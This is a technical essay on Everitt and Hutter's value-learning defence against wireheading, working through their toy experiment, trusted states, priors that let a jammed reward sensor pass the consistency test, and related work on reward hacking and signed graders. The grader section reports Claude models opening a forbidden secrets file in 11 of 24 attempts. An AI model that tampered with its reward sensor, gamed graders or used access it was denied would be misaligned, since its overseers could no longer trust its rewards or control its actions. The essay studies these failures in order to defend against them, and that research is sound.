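Everitt and Hutter tried the method in their toy experiment, which has 20 states. Their published code numbers these from 0 to 19. Each of the five positions has four consecutive numbers, one each for a sensor that works, reverses the reward, is stuck at 3 or is stuck at −3, in that order. The states with a working sensor are therefore 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16.

The ten candidates, u₀ to u₉, are two constants, two straight lines, two sine waves and four sums of a line and a sine wave. They are unrelated to the two chess functions. The code rounds each value to the nearest whole reward from −3 to 3. It gives uᵢ a prior probability proportional to 1/(1 + i), which favours the simpler functions at the start of the list. These fractions sum to about 2.929, so u₀ has probability 1/2.929, or 0.3414, and u₁ has half that.

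The code computes B from this prior by passing each candidate's reward through the sensor of the state in question. The constrained agent then has to recover the prior from B, using two trusted states, 4 and 8:

| Candidate | Reward in state 4 | Reward in state 8 | Recovered probability | Obtained from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0 | 0 | 0.3414 | B(0\|4) |
| u₁ | 3 | 3 | 0.1707 | B(3\|8) |
| u₂ | 3 | 1 | 0.1138 | B(1\|8) − C(u₅) |
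| u₃ | −3 | −1 | 0.0854 | B(−3\|4) |
| u₄ | 2 | −2 | 0.0683 | B(2\|4) |
| u₅ | 1 | 1 | 0.0569 | B(1\|4) |
| u₆ | 3 | −1 | 0.0488 | B(−1\|8) − C(u₃) |
| u₇ | 3 | 2 | 0.0427 | B(2\|8) |
| u₈ | −1 | −3 | 0.0379 | B(−1\|4) |
| u₉ | −2 | 0 | 0.0341 | B(−2\|4) |

The program solves all the equations at once, but a reader can follow the solution by hand. In state 4, six candidates each give a reward that no other candidate gives, so the predicted probability of that reward is the candidate's prior probability. The other four, u₁, u₂, u₆ and u₇, all give a reward of 3, so state 4 determines only the sum of their probabilities, 0.3760.

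State 8 separates the four candidates that were tied in state 4. Only u₁ gives a reward of 3 and only u₇ gives 2, so the predicted probabilities of those rewards are C(u₁) and C(u₇). Both u₂ and u₅ give a reward of 1, which has a predicted probability of 0.1707. C(u₅) is already known from state 4 to be 0.0569, so C(u₂) = 0.1707 − 0.0569 = 0.1138. The same subtraction with u₃ gives C(u₆). The two states supply fourteen equations for ten unknowns, so the extra equations can be used as checks. For instance, the values of C for the four tied candidates add up to 0.3760, which matches the prediction for state 4.

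Everitt and Hutter call the two states "well-selected", and the choice matters. State 0 also has a working sensor, but u₁, u₂, u₆ and u₇ all assign it a 3 as well. If the designer had trusted states 0 and 4, those four candidates would have stayed tied, even though two states are enough by either bound.

The largest error in any recovered probability was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The reward maximiser chose state 2, where the sensor is stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose state 4, which is intact. That state's value was 0.959, the average of its ten rewards weighted by their recovered probabilities. The next best intact state, state 16, had a value of about 0.68. The code accepts an action if B and C differ by at most 0.01 for each reward.

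### How a tampered state came to pass

The code also runs the agent for several steps. The agent updates its beliefs after each reward but plans only one step ahead. In the published run, the true utility function was u₅. The agent went to state 4 and observed a reward of 1. Only u₅ gives state 4 a value of 1, so this single reward ruled out the other nine candidates. The agent then moved to state 16, which has a value of 2 under u₅, and stayed there.

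By this time, six states had passed the test: the five intact ones and state 17, which has a reversed sensor. Under u₅, the value of state 17 is about −0.19, which rounds to 0. Reversing 0 changes nothing, so the reversed sensor passes, as it does in the neutral chess position.

State 17 would have failed the test before the agent learned anything, because the original prior gives it a reward of 3 with probability 0.33 and −3 with probability 0.16, and reversing the sensor swaps these probabilities. So learning can weaken the test. Once the agent is certain of its utility function, a tampered sensor passes in any state where it shows the value the agent expects. A sensor stuck at 3 would pass in any state that u₅ valued at 3, but u₅ values all 20 states below 3. In this run the agent had no reason to visit state 17, since state 16 was worth more.

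### What the exact recovery is evidence for

The set-up guaranteed an error as small as 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The code generated B from a prior over the same ten functions that the agent used to interpret B, so an exact solution to b = Mc had to exist. Once the two states separated the candidates, any correct program would find it.

Researchers who infer hidden causes from measurements call this an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* defines it as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to create synthetic data and to invert it. The paper cites an earlier warning that the program generating the data should have no connection to the program that inverts it, since otherwise the inversion may be trivial. But *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, describes recovery with the same model as a natural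 first test, whose failure shows that something is wrong with the program. The 2016 experiment passes that test, which shows that the algebra and the code are right but gives almost no evidence about predictors that learn from data.

Most importantly, the experiment does not test whether agreement extends beyond the trusted states. Extraction enforces B = C only in those states, while the agreement condition covers every intact state. States 0, 12 and 16 also passed, because B's predictions there came from the same prior. A learned predictor might fit the extracted prior in states 4 and 8 but differ from it in state 12, and an honest visit to state 12 would then fail the test. A more informative experiment would train the predictor on rewards without giving it the list of candidates, then count how many intact states outside the trusted set still pass.

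Another, smaller limitation of the experiment is that the code does not draw the true utility function from the prior. The two constant functions, u₀ and u₁, together hold 51% of the prior, but the code never chooses either as the true function. The agent therefore recovered, to sixteen decimal places, a prior that did not match this procedure. This did little harm in the published run, where one reward was enough to identify the true function.

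The candidates also take the state number as input, so their values can change with the sensor's condition. For example, states 16 and 17 share a position, but u₅ assigns 2 to one and 0 to the other. Everitt and Hutter's argument against wireheading requires utility functions that ignore the sensor's condition, and most of these candidates don't. The agent still stayed in an intact state in the test, but the experiment does not check the kind of utility function that the theory recommends.

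### The cost of trusting the wrong state

Extraction depends entirely on the designer's judgement about which states are intact. Suppose the designer treats a lost chess position as intact when its sensor is reversed, and the predictor has learned about the reversal. The predictor then assigns probability 1/3 to a reward of −1 and 2/3 to a reward of 1. Solving b = Mc gives C(u₁) = 1/3 and C(u₂) = 2/3, which swaps the correct probabilities.

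The test does not correct the mistake, because losing with the reversed sensor passes and losing with a working sensor fails. The reversed sensor passes because the designer fitted the prior to exactly that case. Under the extracted prior, the lost position is worth −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 and staying neutral is worth 0, so one wrong state is enough to make the agent reverse its sensor and lose on purpose.

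The designer cannot learn from the agent's rewards which states have uncorrupted rewards. To prove their general impossibility result, Everitt and colleagues show that for any true reward function and any pattern of sensor faults, there is a second world in which the true rewards are flipped and the faults are changed so that every observation stays the same. For example, a chess agent whose judge rewards losses and whose sensor always reverses the verdict sees the same thing as an ordinary chess agent, however many games it plays. The designer therefore needs some other way to know that a state's rewards are uncorrupted. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a robot that is back in the lab, where its designers have made reward corruption virtually impossible.

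### Finding states to trust

Everitt and Hutter similarly suggest running or simulating the agent in situations where it is certainly not deluding itself, and recording the states it passes through. The advantage is that the designer only needs to know when the recording took place, and doesn't have to decode the agent's internal description of those states.

A recent method for ordinary reinforcement learners depends on the same kind of data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that checks a surprising experience before learning from it. The agent trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and scores both by its current estimate of value. It keeps the experience only if the first copy scores at least as well as the second. The check is useless unless the initial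 estimate comes from experience free of tampering, and the paper gets such experience in two ways:

- In small grid worlds, the agent first trains in a version of the world from which the designers have removed the opportunity to cheat.
- In simulated robots, the agent starts from random movements, which are unlikely to trigger the fault. One robot arm, for example, earns a false bonus of 50 only after holding its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames.

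In a task where the agent has to move a box, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough to prevent cheating in every run. Without any, the agent did no better than a standard learner. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences, much as one wrong trusted state does in the chess example. Their second source of data is safe only because random behaviour rarely finds the fault, so it becomes less reliable as agents improve.

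For tasks done entirely on a computer, designers can do more to secure the reward. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, describes a set-up in which the agent can act only through recorded paths, and a separate process that the agent cannot reach signs each record. After the task, a grader with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the task's services. Before release, each grader must give full marks to honest solutions and zero to a set of scripted cheats. The three published tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats.

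This is close to what a trusted state requires, because anyone can recompute the reward and compare it with what the agent received. The guarantee covers only cheats someone has thought of, and Ghosh adds a scripted cheat for each newly discovered hole. It also depends on the grader checking the right things. In one task, Claude models opened a forbidden file of secrets in 11 of 24 attempts, which a grader that checked only the final result would have missed. Ghosh works for a company that licenses further tasks of this kind, so independent attempts to break the graders would be valuable. Outside a computer, it is rarely possible to restrict the agent to recorded paths.

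### Doing nothing

The designer can look for a trusted action instead of a trusted state. Everitt and Hutter propose the null action, in which the agent does nothing. If doing nothing cannot tamper with the sensor, every state it might lead to is a trusted state, and the designer can put all of them into b = Mc. The designer still has to identify those states.

The same idea has caused problems in research on side effects. Some methods penalise an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but likely to cause a crash for a car on a highway. The designer could instead use a policy that experts know to be safe, but Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and is not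 always feasible. Their concern is harm to the world, but a crash can also break a sensor, and doing nothing won't fix a sensor that is already jammed.

Even where the null action is safe, the designer may learn very little from it. A chess agent that does nothing stays in the neutral position, which can't be used to distinguish the two candidate utility functions. The lost position can, but the agent has to play to get there. The same problem probably arises in general, because people feel sure about situations in which little happens, and most candidate utility functions agree about those situations for the same reason. A designer needs trustworthy states on which the candidates disagree, and these can be hard to find.

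### Detecting faulty states

If the designer cannot certify enough states, an algorithm may be able to infer which ones are faulty by assuming something about what faults look like. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually from one state to the next and that corrupted rewards differ sharply from those of nearby states. The designer supplies a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than the distance between them. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break this limit, then marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until it reaches one that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state.

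Tests of the detection algorithm used two five-by-five grids in which the true reward rises from 6 to 10 towards a goal, while a few faulty cells show 11 when their true reward is 6. An agent that treated the observed rewards as true earned an average true reward of 48 out of a possible 64. An agent using the detection algorithm earned 64 in both grids, but needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards.

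The assumption suits a grid better than a chessboard, where a single move can turn a won game into a lost one. A distance measure loose enough to allow such sudden changes would also allow most faults. A sensor that reverses every reward would go unnoticed too, because the rewards would still change gradually. Mancuso and colleagues acknowledge that the distance measure has to fit the reward function, so the designer must already know a good deal about the true reward.

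Another option is to get several reports on the same state. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the sensor there is faulty, the agent has no other report to compare. Everitt and colleagues consider feedback that can also describe other states, such as a supervisor's evaluation of a past situation. If at most q states have faulty sensors, a majority vote among reports from more than 2q different states gives the true reward, because correct reports must outnumber false ones. With two possible faults, five reports are enough. A single report from a state known to be safe is also enough.

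A designer could use this to extend a small set of trusted states to a larger one, by checking whether the reward the agent observes in a new state matches the majority verdict on it. The vote relies on the assumption that faults depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. If a judge misjudges a particular chess position, all five reports will contain the same wrong verdict, and the vote won't correct it.

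## When many utility priors fit the same predictions

Even if every trusted state is intact, the equation b = Mc may not determine the utility prior. It uses the predictor's beliefs about each state separately, which don't specify how the utilities of different states are related.

Suppose the chess agent doesn't know how its judge scores two unusual endings: stalemate, and a "bare king", where the opponent has only a king left. The judge gives each ending either 1 or 0, and the predictor assigns probability 0.5 to a reward of 1 in each. There are four possible utility functions, and at least three very different priors over them fit the predictions exactly:

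| Utility of stalemate | Utility of bare king | Equal prior | Independent prior | Opposite prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Two trusted states with two possible rewards give three independent equations for four unknowns. This leaves the probability that both endings are worth 1 free to take any value from 0 to 1/2.

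The choice of prior affects what the agent learns from a reward. After the agent observes a reward of 1 for stalemate, the probability that a bare king is also worth 1 becomes 1 under the equal prior, 1/2 under the independent prior and 0 under the opposite prior. In the one-step model, this doesn't change the agent's behaviour in these states. By Theorem 14, the value of an action that passes the test depends only on the average utility of each state it might lead to, and the three priors give the same averages.

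The choice of prior does matter if the agent acts again. Suppose that after seeing the reward for stalemate, the agent can play either for a bare king or for a third ending with a certain reward of 0.6. If the judge scores stalemate and bare king alike, an agent with the equal prior averages 0.8 in the second game. With the independent prior, it always takes the 0.6. With the opposite prior, it averages 0.3, because it plays for a bare king exactly when a bare king is worth nothing. These figures, like the table, follow from the definitions of B and C, not from a paper.

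A designer might adopt one of these priors without noticing that there was a choice. The least-squares formula fails here because the columns of M are dependent, but many numerical packages then return the solution with the smallest sum of squares. In this example, that solution is the independent prior, so the agent would never generalise from one ending to the other.

The same problem arises in ordinary prediction. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents that predict the tosses of a coin. One believes that each toss independently comes up heads with probability 2/3. The other believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, but the first agent gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, while the second still gives 1/3.

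Wen and colleagues also show how this can lead to a bad decision. A website recommends two films out of four to a customer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type is almost certain to enjoy the first film and dislike the second, and the other type has the opposite tastes. Both types are lukewarm about the last two films. Judged individually, the last two look better, because the customer has a 62% chance of enjoying each of them and a 50% chance of enjoying each of the first two. But if the website recommends the last two, there is a more than 10% chance that the customer enjoys neither, whereas the customer is almost certain to enjoy one of the first two.

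### Predicting several rewards together

The missing information is in the predictor's joint predictions, the probabilities it assigns to combinations of rewards in several states. In the chess example, the designer needs only one more number, the probability that both endings get a reward of 1. A probability of 1/2 gives the equal prior, 1/4 the independent prior and 0 the opposite prior.

Joint predictions can also greatly reduce the number of trusted states needed. With |R| possible rewards, k states have |R|ᵏ possible combinations of rewards. If each candidate utility function produces a different combination, its prior probability equals the predicted probability of that combination. This requires |R|ᵏ to be at least |U|. For a thousand candidates and three rewards, seven states can be enough, since 3⁷ is 2,187, whereas predictions for single states require at least 500 states. Seven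 is a best case, and this result follows from the definitions rather than from a published theorem.

The designer can get joint predictions from any predictor that learns from rewards. To find the probability of a 1 for both endings, the designer gets the predictor's probability of a 1 for stalemate, updates the predictor on that reward, gets its new probability of a 1 for a bare king, and multiplies the two probabilities. The one-step model's B(r|s) cannot be used this way because it does not take earlier rewards into account.

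This method relies on the statistical theory of exchangeable sequences. A sequence of observations is exchangeable for an observer if reordering the observations does not change the probability the observer assigns to them. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with draws from an urn of white and coloured balls. If the order of the draws carries no information, the observer's probabilities are the same as if someone had picked the urn's composition at random from a prior and then drawn balls with replacement. De Finetti's representation theorem establishes this for any infinite exchangeable sequence. The prior is unique, so an observer who only makes predictions has implicitly committed to one prior.

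To apply the theorem to rewards, suppose the designer draws trusted states at random and records each with its reward. Fortini and Petrone note that a problem with randomly drawn inputs reduces to the ordinary exchangeable case. If the predictor treats the pairs as exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem provides a unique prior over the ways rewards depend on states. For this to be a prior over utility functions, the predictor must also assign probability 1 to getting the same reward on a second visit to the same state. Otherwise the prior also covers judges who score the same state inconsistently. The coin that always lands the same way is like a single state with a fixed but unknown utility, while the coin with independent tosses is like a judge who scores the state at random each time.

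*Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences* (2025) confirms that a statistician who specifies only the predictions can in principle recover the prior. One way to do so is predictive resampling, which *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) describes as a simulation that draws an imaginary observation from the current prediction, updates the prediction as though the observation were real, and repeats. The results match those of ordinary Bayesian inference when the sequence is exchangeable.

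A single pass through the trusted states gives the value learner an imaginary reward for each one, and together these rewards form a complete utility function on those states. Many passes produce a sample from C, so the designer no longer needs a list of candidates, although the sample contains no information about any other state. This application is inferred from the theory, and nobody appears to have tried it on a reward predictor.

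The main difficulty is making the predictor's answers independent of the order of the questions. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for this property, called exchangeability. The prediction may depend on which observations have occurred but not on their order, and the probability of seeing one result and then another must equal the probability of seeing them in the reverse order. There is no particular reason to expect a neural network trained on a stream of rewards to satisfy either condition. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) describes constructing exchangeable predictions as challenging outside a few well-known cases.

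Being able to ask a model for joint predictions also doesn't guarantee that they're good. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding a small extra network to an image classifier barely changed its single predictions but greatly improved its joint ones. Developers who test only a reward predictor's single predictions could therefore miss large errors in how it relates one state's reward to another's.

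### Choosing among the priors that fit

If joint predictions are unavailable, the designer needs another rule for choosing a prior. Statisticians face this choice when they ask an expert what data to expect and then look for a prior that implies the expert's answers. In *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, Manderson and Goudie (2023) automate the search by adjusting the settings of a family of priors until the implied predictions are as close as possible to the expert's. They find that many very different priors often fit equally well, because the observable quantity usually has fewer dimensions than the parameters behind it. Among these, they prefer the prior with the largest spread in each parameter, to add as little unsupported confidence as possible.

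The preference is sensible, but it cannot be used to choose among the three priors in the chess example if the parameters are the utilities of the two endings, because the spread of each utility depends only on the single predictions, which are the same for all three. Choosing the prior with the greatest entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, would pick the independent prior, under which the agent learns nothing about one ending from the other. Fortini and Petrone make the general point that a Bayesian who expects to learn from data must not treat the observations as independent.

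The designer can instead restrict the candidates. If the judge follows either a modern rulebook that scores both endings 0 or an old one that scores both 1, only the equal prior fits. The 2016 experiment used this approach. About 8 × 10¹⁶ functions map its 20 states to its 7 rewards, and Everitt and Hutter's code allowed ten of them. In a more ambitious example, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) presents a model that learns how the weather in different places varies together, although its training scores the forecasts only one variable at a time. The model can learn this because its design limits how its forecasts can vary. Its developers can check the joint forecasts against real weather, but the designer of a value learner has no comparable record of u* for checking the utility prior.

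### The prior that lets every action pass

The worst case arises when the designer allows every function from states to rewards. For a finite set of states, consider the prior

C(u) = ∏_s B(u(s)|s),

which multiplies together the predicted probabilities of the rewards that u assigns. To find the probability that this product prior gives to reward r in state s, add up C(u) over all functions with u(s) = r. Each other state s′ contributes a factor of Σ_r′ B(r′|s′), which is 1, so that

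C(r|s) = B(r|s).

This holds for every state, including those with tampered sensors, so the agreement condition is satisfied and the consistency test excludes nothing. Theorem 14 remains true but no longer offers any protection. The average utility of a state is now the average reward that the agent expects to observe there, which makes the agent a reinforcement learner. Everitt and Hutter do not discuss this prior, but the result follows from their definitions alone.

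The smallest example has one board position and two sensor conditions. With an intact sensor, the predictor assigns probability 0.3 to a reward of 1 and 0.7 to a reward of 0. With the sensor jammed at 1, it assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1. The last two columns compare the product prior with a prior over functions that ignore the sensor:

| Sensor | Predicted probability of reward 1 | Product prior | Utility ignores the sensor |
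|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Jammed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Under the product prior, both conditions pass the test, and the agent jams its sensor because that is worth 1 instead of 0.3. In effect, the agent is certain that the position becomes good when the sensor jams. If utility cannot depend on the sensor, only two functions remain. One assigns the position 1 in both conditions and has probability 0.3, and the other assigns it 0 in both and has probability 0.7. The test then excludes the jammed sensor because the predicted value of 1 does not match the prior of 0.3.

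A designer who extracts the prior from trusted states alone would not necessarily arrive at the product prior. If every utility function is allowed, the trusted states don't constrain the prior in other states, so the result depends on how the designer chooses the prior there. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible rewards in each untrusted state would exclude jammed sensors. It would also exclude honest actions that lead to untrusted states, unless the predictor assigned equal probability to all rewards there.

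### Utility functions that ignore the sensor

Everitt and Hutter discuss this restriction in a second appendix. They split each state s into an inner state, which includes the chess position and the rest of the world, and the delusion function d_s, which describes the condition of the sensor. A utility function is inner-state-based if its value does not depend on d_s.

Their Theorem 22 concerns a utility agent whose utility function is inner-state-based. The agent's value for an action is then

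V(a) = Σ B(š|a) · u(š),

where š is the inner state. To prove it, add up the probabilities of all the sensor conditions that can accompany each inner state. The condition of the sensor drops out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Theorem 22 is more general than Hibbard's worked examples, but its proof takes one line because the definition already assumes most of what the designer wants.

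Corollary 24 extends the result to value learning. If every candidate utility function is inner-state-based, the constrained agent's averaged utility function is too, because an average of functions that ignore the sensor also ignores the sensor. Combined with Theorem 14, this removes the agent's motive to tamper with the evidence about u* or to value tampering for its own sake.

The restriction has another benefit, which Everitt and Hutter do not mention. Once a prior agrees with B in a position where the sensor is intact, it assigns the same probabilities to that position under every other sensor condition. Each trusted state therefore determines what C predicts for all its tampered versions.

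Ignoring the jammed sensor addresses the safety problem, but it does not settle how the positions relate. The designer could still form a product prior over inner states by multiplying the predictions for intact sensors. This prior would exclude the jammed sensor, but the agent would learn nothing about a bare king from its reward for stalemate. To solve the learning problem, the designer still needs joint predictions or a narrower list of candidates.

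### A candidate that scores the reward signal

Example 23 in the appendix shows what can go wrong without the restriction. Take any utility function u′ that ignores the sensor, and define a second function by

u_RL(s) = d_s(u′(s)).

This function values a state at the reward the sensor shows when the judge follows u′. It is a legitimate function of the state because the state includes the sensor, but it gives a jammed sensor the highest possible score. A utility agent with this utility function can therefore wirehead.

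Everitt and Hutter point out that a function of this type is always consistent with the observed reward, whether or not the sensor is intact. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that treat the sending of reward as their goal. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little prior probability to ever give the agent enough incentive to wirehead.

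This hope is reasonable as long as the agent only sees rewards from intact states. In those states, u′ and u_RL predict the same reward, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If u′ starts out 1% as probable as u_RL, it stays 1% as probable however many games the agent plays in intact states.

A single accident can change this. Return to the position with a 0.3 chance of being worth 1, and suppose that the prior gives the ordinary functions a total probability of 99% and their reward-scoring versions 1%:

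1. The agent visits the position with an intact sensor and observes 0. This rules out the functions that score the position 1, and the reward-scoring version of the remaining function still has a probability of 1%.
2. The sensor then jams by accident, and the agent observes 1 in the same position. The ordinary function assigned this state a 0, so Bayes' rule eliminates it.
3. Only the reward-scoring function remains, with probability 1. Jamming the sensor now passes the test and is worth 1, while the intact position is worth 0.

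The same thing happens if the initial share is one in a million, so a small prior probability does not protect against this kind of accident. If the designer had excluded reward-scoring functions, the second observation would have ruled out every candidate. Bayes' rule would then have given zero divided by zero, and the designer could at least have seen that something was wrong. This calculation extends Example 23 and is not in Everitt and Hutter's paper. It assumes that the agent updates on the accidental reading as if it were genuine, as their formula requires.

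### Functions that almost ignore the sensor

Since exact independence may be hard to arrange, Everitt and Hutter also consider functions whose value changes by at most ε when the sensor's condition changes. Theorem 25 shows that the value of any action then differs by at most ε from its value with the sensor intact. An agent with such a function might still tamper, but it would sacrifice at most ε of utility elsewhere to do so. The approximation is useful only if rewards are finely graded. In chess, with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the smallest possible change is 1, so any ε below 1 requires exact independence.

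As a source of such functions they propose convolutional utility functions, named after the operation that image-recognition networks use to look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture. The agent's representation of the world is a long string of bits. A small function scores each short window of the string, and the utility of the state is the sum of the scores. A function of this kind might count happy people, wherever they are. The proposal rests on three assumptions:

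- The string has a structure similar to that of the real world, so that things that are close together in the world are close together in the string.
- The designer cares about equally about all parts of the world.
- The condition of the sensor affects only a small part of the string.

The third assumption limits how much tampering can change the total. For example, if the sensor occupies 100 consecutive bits and each window is 20 bits long, at most 119 windows overlap the sensor, so with scores between 0 and 1, ε is at most 119. This is small compared with the utility of a world described by billions of bits, but the agent's decisions depend on the differences it can make. An honest action that improves a region of 50 bits changes at most 69 windows, so tampering could still be the more attractive choice.

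The other assumptions limit where the method applies. Checkmate depends on how pieces across the whole board work together, so a sum of scores for small patches would describe it badly. A neural network may also spread information about a sensor across its whole representation. Everitt and Hutter leave to further research whether the assumptions are plausible. They also suggest that the construction may be unnecessary, because the class of all computable utility functions might carry no substantial risk. The reward-scoring functions are a good reason to doubt this, since they are computable whenever u′ and the sensor's behaviour are.

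### Does the designer have to find the sensor after all?

With the consistency test, the designer did not have to locate the sensor in the agent's internal description of the world. Taken literally, the restriction to utility functions that ignore the sensor brings that problem back, because the designer can only check whether a function ignores the sensor by knowing which part of the description to change.

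One way for the designer to manage with somewhat less is to let the candidate utility functions depend only on features known to describe the board. This requires finding the board but not the sensor, and it is safe if the features describe the board itself rather than a camera's picture of it. Hibbard's utility agent needs something similar. The approach gets harder when the agent learns its own model of the world.

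The designer can also collect pairs of states in a laboratory by setting up a position, recording the agent's internal state, disconnecting or jamming the sensor, and recording the state again. Any candidate that gives the two states different values depends on the sensor, so the designer can discard it without knowing how the network represents the sensor. In the 2016 experiment, this check would discard even u₅, the true function in the published run.

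*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this approach. It divides the representation of a prompt and response into factors that determine the reward and spurious factors that do not. One of its theorems gives conditions under which a learner can recover the relevant factors, up to a reversible change of encoding. The theorem requires training data from several environments that differ only in the spurious factors, with the same relation between the relevant factors and the reward in each.

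For a value learner, the spurious factor would be the sensor's condition, which the designer would vary while keeping everything else fixed. The designer would also have to supply the correct rewards from a source other than the sensor. A jammed sensor's readings depend on its condition, so a learner trained on them would treat that condition as relevant.

With paired states, the designer therefore has to produce examples of tampering instead of interpreting the network. This is an improvement, but the examples cover only the kinds of tampering the designer thought of. A candidate might be unaffected by a jammed sensor and still assign a high value to a state in which the agent has bribed the judge's assistant.

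### What data can settle about a reward function

If two utility functions predict exactly the same data from the designer, Bayes' rule never changes their relative probability. The prior therefore determines how much more the agent believes in one than the other, however much of that data it collects. Researchers on identifiability study which reward functions a given kind of data can distinguish.

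In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together the reward functions that would produce the same data. They do this for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. The ambiguity within a group is harmless if all its members lead to the same result in the intended application, such as the same best policy. Their reward functions can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, so they cover more possibilities than u(s), which depends only on the state.

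One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. In chess, shaping could add a bonus for entering a position with an extra queen and a matching penalty for leaving it. Over a whole game, the bonuses and penalties cancel except for a term that depends on the starting position. Skalse and colleagues prove that when this term is zero, even someone who knows the exact total reward of every possible game cannot detect the shaping.

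Utility functions that depend only on the state leave less room for shaping, because the added term normally depends on two successive states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an expert's behaviour determines such a function up to an added constant if and only if, for every non-constant function Φ of the state, there is at least one state where the choice of action changes the expected next value of Φ. Roughly, this means the expert's actions must have enough effect on what happens next.

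States that never appear in the data are a more serious problem for value learning. Skalse and colleagues find that data from whole games do not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that an expert's behaviour does not constrain the reward in situations the expert never visits. If nobody tampers with a sensor during training, no amount of such data can show whether the true utility function depends on the sensor. The designer has to either limit the candidates to utility functions that don't depend on the sensor or collect examples of tampering labelled with the correct rewards.

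Human comparisons can describe situations that the agent has not visited, but under the usual model they reveal only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that they reveal these differences only within the range of comparisons people made. A value learner needs absolute reward levels, because the test compares the probabilities of particular rewards.

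A few known values can supply these levels. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that fixing the reward of one reference action in each state makes the best-fitting reward function unique. When the model must also learn how uncertain each reward is, comparisons alone are again not enough, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number changes no prediction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two absolute questions about each response are enough to determine the averages and spreads if utilities follow a bell curve. For instance, if a response's utility exceeds 0 with probability 84% and exceeds 1 with probability 50%, its average must be 1 and its spread about 1.

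Rewards from trusted states could play a similar role, since each fixes the level of u in one state. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources with different ambiguities always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and recommend collecting data in several. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments can transfer to a new one, even if the data do not determine the reward completely.

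These results all assume that the learner has the right model of how people produce the data. For example, Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between parts of games can reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of people's mistakes indicates how close two options are. But this advantage depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula.

With the wrong model, the data can single out one reward function that is not the true one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study people who judge a short stretch of behaviour partly by where it is likely to lead. A chess player, for example, might prefer to win a queen only because it helps win the game. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same state, and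 the comparisons connect all the states, the method learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward, up to a constant.

An environment with three states shows the consequences. An ordinary state has reward 0, an unpleasant intermediate state has reward −1, and the goal has a large reward. The agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state and usually has to wait there a long time. People value the intermediate state highly because the goal comes next. An agent that mistakes this value for reward stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 at every step, the lowest possible average.

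## When no utility prior fits exactly

A designer can shorten the list of candidate utility functions until only one prior matches the predictions. But if the list is too short, no prior will match them exactly. Everitt and Hutter ask to what extent an approximate match would then be enough, but leave the question open.

### When a valid prior exists

Each column of M lists the predictions an agent would make if it were certain of one candidate utility function. The entries of a prior c are non-negative weights that sum to 1, so b = Mc has a valid solution exactly when b is a weighted average of the columns of M.

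Suppose a chess judge gives a reward of 1 or 0 for a checkmate, and a reward of 1 or 0 for a win on time (when the opponent's clock runs out). The designer lists three candidate utility functions. The predictor assigns probability 0.3 to a reward of 1 after a checkmate and 0.6 to a reward of 1 after a win on time.

| Candidate | Checkmate | Win on time | Solution of b = Mc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither counts | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
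| Only checkmate counts | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Both count | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

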